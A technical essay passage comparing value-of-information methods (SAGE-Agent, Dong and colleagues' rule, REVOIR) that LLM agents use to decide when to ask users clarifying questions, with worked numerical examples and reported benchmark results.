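Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use the value of information to choose questions about tool-call arguments. Their system, SAGE-Agent, lists the calls that the user might want and gives each a probability. It then scores a question by how much the answer should raise the probability of the best candidate:

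value = expected probability of the best call after the answer − probability of the best call now

With the three jobs, the best candidate now has a probability of 0.6. Possible questions score as follows:

| Question | Expected probability after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three jobs? | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Is it the training run? | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Is it the data export? | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
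| Do you want to cancel a job? | 0.6 | 0 |

In the second row, a "yes" (60% likely) identifies the right call. A "no" (40% likely) leaves the test run and the data export, and the test run is then 75% likely to be right. The expected probability of choosing the right call is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. The last question has no value because its answer doesn't help distinguish between the candidates.

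SAGE-Agent subtracts a penalty from a question's score for each earlier question about the same argument. In the experiments the penalty was 0.5, so asking "which job?" a second time would score 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The system stops asking when the best score falls below a tenth of the leading candidate's probability.

An agent can sometimes use available data to resolve an ambiguous request instead of asking the user. In the paper's example, a user wants to call "Alex from work" and has two contacts named Alex. Only one has a work number, so the agent can call that one.

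Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent with simulated users on tasks such as booking travel and trading stocks. With GPT-4o and ambiguous requests, it got 59.7% of the tool calls fully right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The most accurate of the four other methods got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions. If the paper's margins describe the spread across its 213 ambiguous tasks, the drop in questions is clearly more than chance, but the four-point gain in accuracy is less certain.

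The system was not very good at recognising when to ask. It still asked 1.08 questions per task on requests that already contained all the necessary information, only slightly fewer than on ambiguous ones. The paper describes this as close to the ideal of zero, which overstates how well it did.

SAGE-Agent can also miss hallucinated arguments, because it treats any argument the model has filled in as certain and any argument marked "unknown" as uncertain. The system can ask about the job if the model marks it as unknown, but if the model invents abc123, the call runs. To prevent this, a detector would first have to find the doubtful argument, for example from its token probabilities, and mark it as unknown.

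The score also leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the training run is 95% likely to be the right job, with the other two at 4% and 1%. The best question is then worth 0.05, which is below the stopping point of 0.095, so SAGE-Agent cancels the training run. Dong and colleagues' rule includes the harm, as the thresholds in the MICE experiment did. If a wrong cancellation carries a penalty of 9, acting now is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9, so the agent should ask.

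Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the competitors for each condition. In the medical task, where a right answer was worth ten times as much as in the animal-guessing game, the agent kept asking questions past the point where a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

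The exceptions occurred when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of the animal and medical tasks, raising the penalty to 0.20 per question gave the rule an average score of −0.96, while an agent that never asked questions scored 0. The model's estimates of how much the answers would help were presumably too high. The rule depends on the model's probabilities, which were less well calibrated for medical diagnosis than for animals.

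Dong and colleagues also assume that every question burdens the user equally. Anthropic's testers became less attentive as the prompts piled up, which suggests otherwise. Besides taking a few seconds to answer, an unnecessary question early in a session may make the user less careful with an important one later.

Asking first is also less useful when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. REVOIR, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), accounts for this by comparing asking a question with acting and waiting for a correction. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR needed fewer clarifying questions and corrections in total than the other methods.

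On simulated household tasks without corrections, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. More reasoning didn't have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini decided whether to ask, it asked very few questions above low reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models, which seemed to use the extra effort to better answer the request as they had understood it.

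Suppose the agent has to rename one of three files, with the same 60% chance of choosing correctly, and having to correct a mistake reduces the value of the result by 0.2. If the user notices every mistake, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than the 0.9 from asking. If the user notices only half of the mistakes and each unnoticed mistake counts as −1, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.16 − 0.2 = 0.56, and the agent should ask. Claude Code's exemption for edits inside a project also assumes that someone will look at the changes later. Cancelling a job may lose hours of computation that a later correction can't recover.
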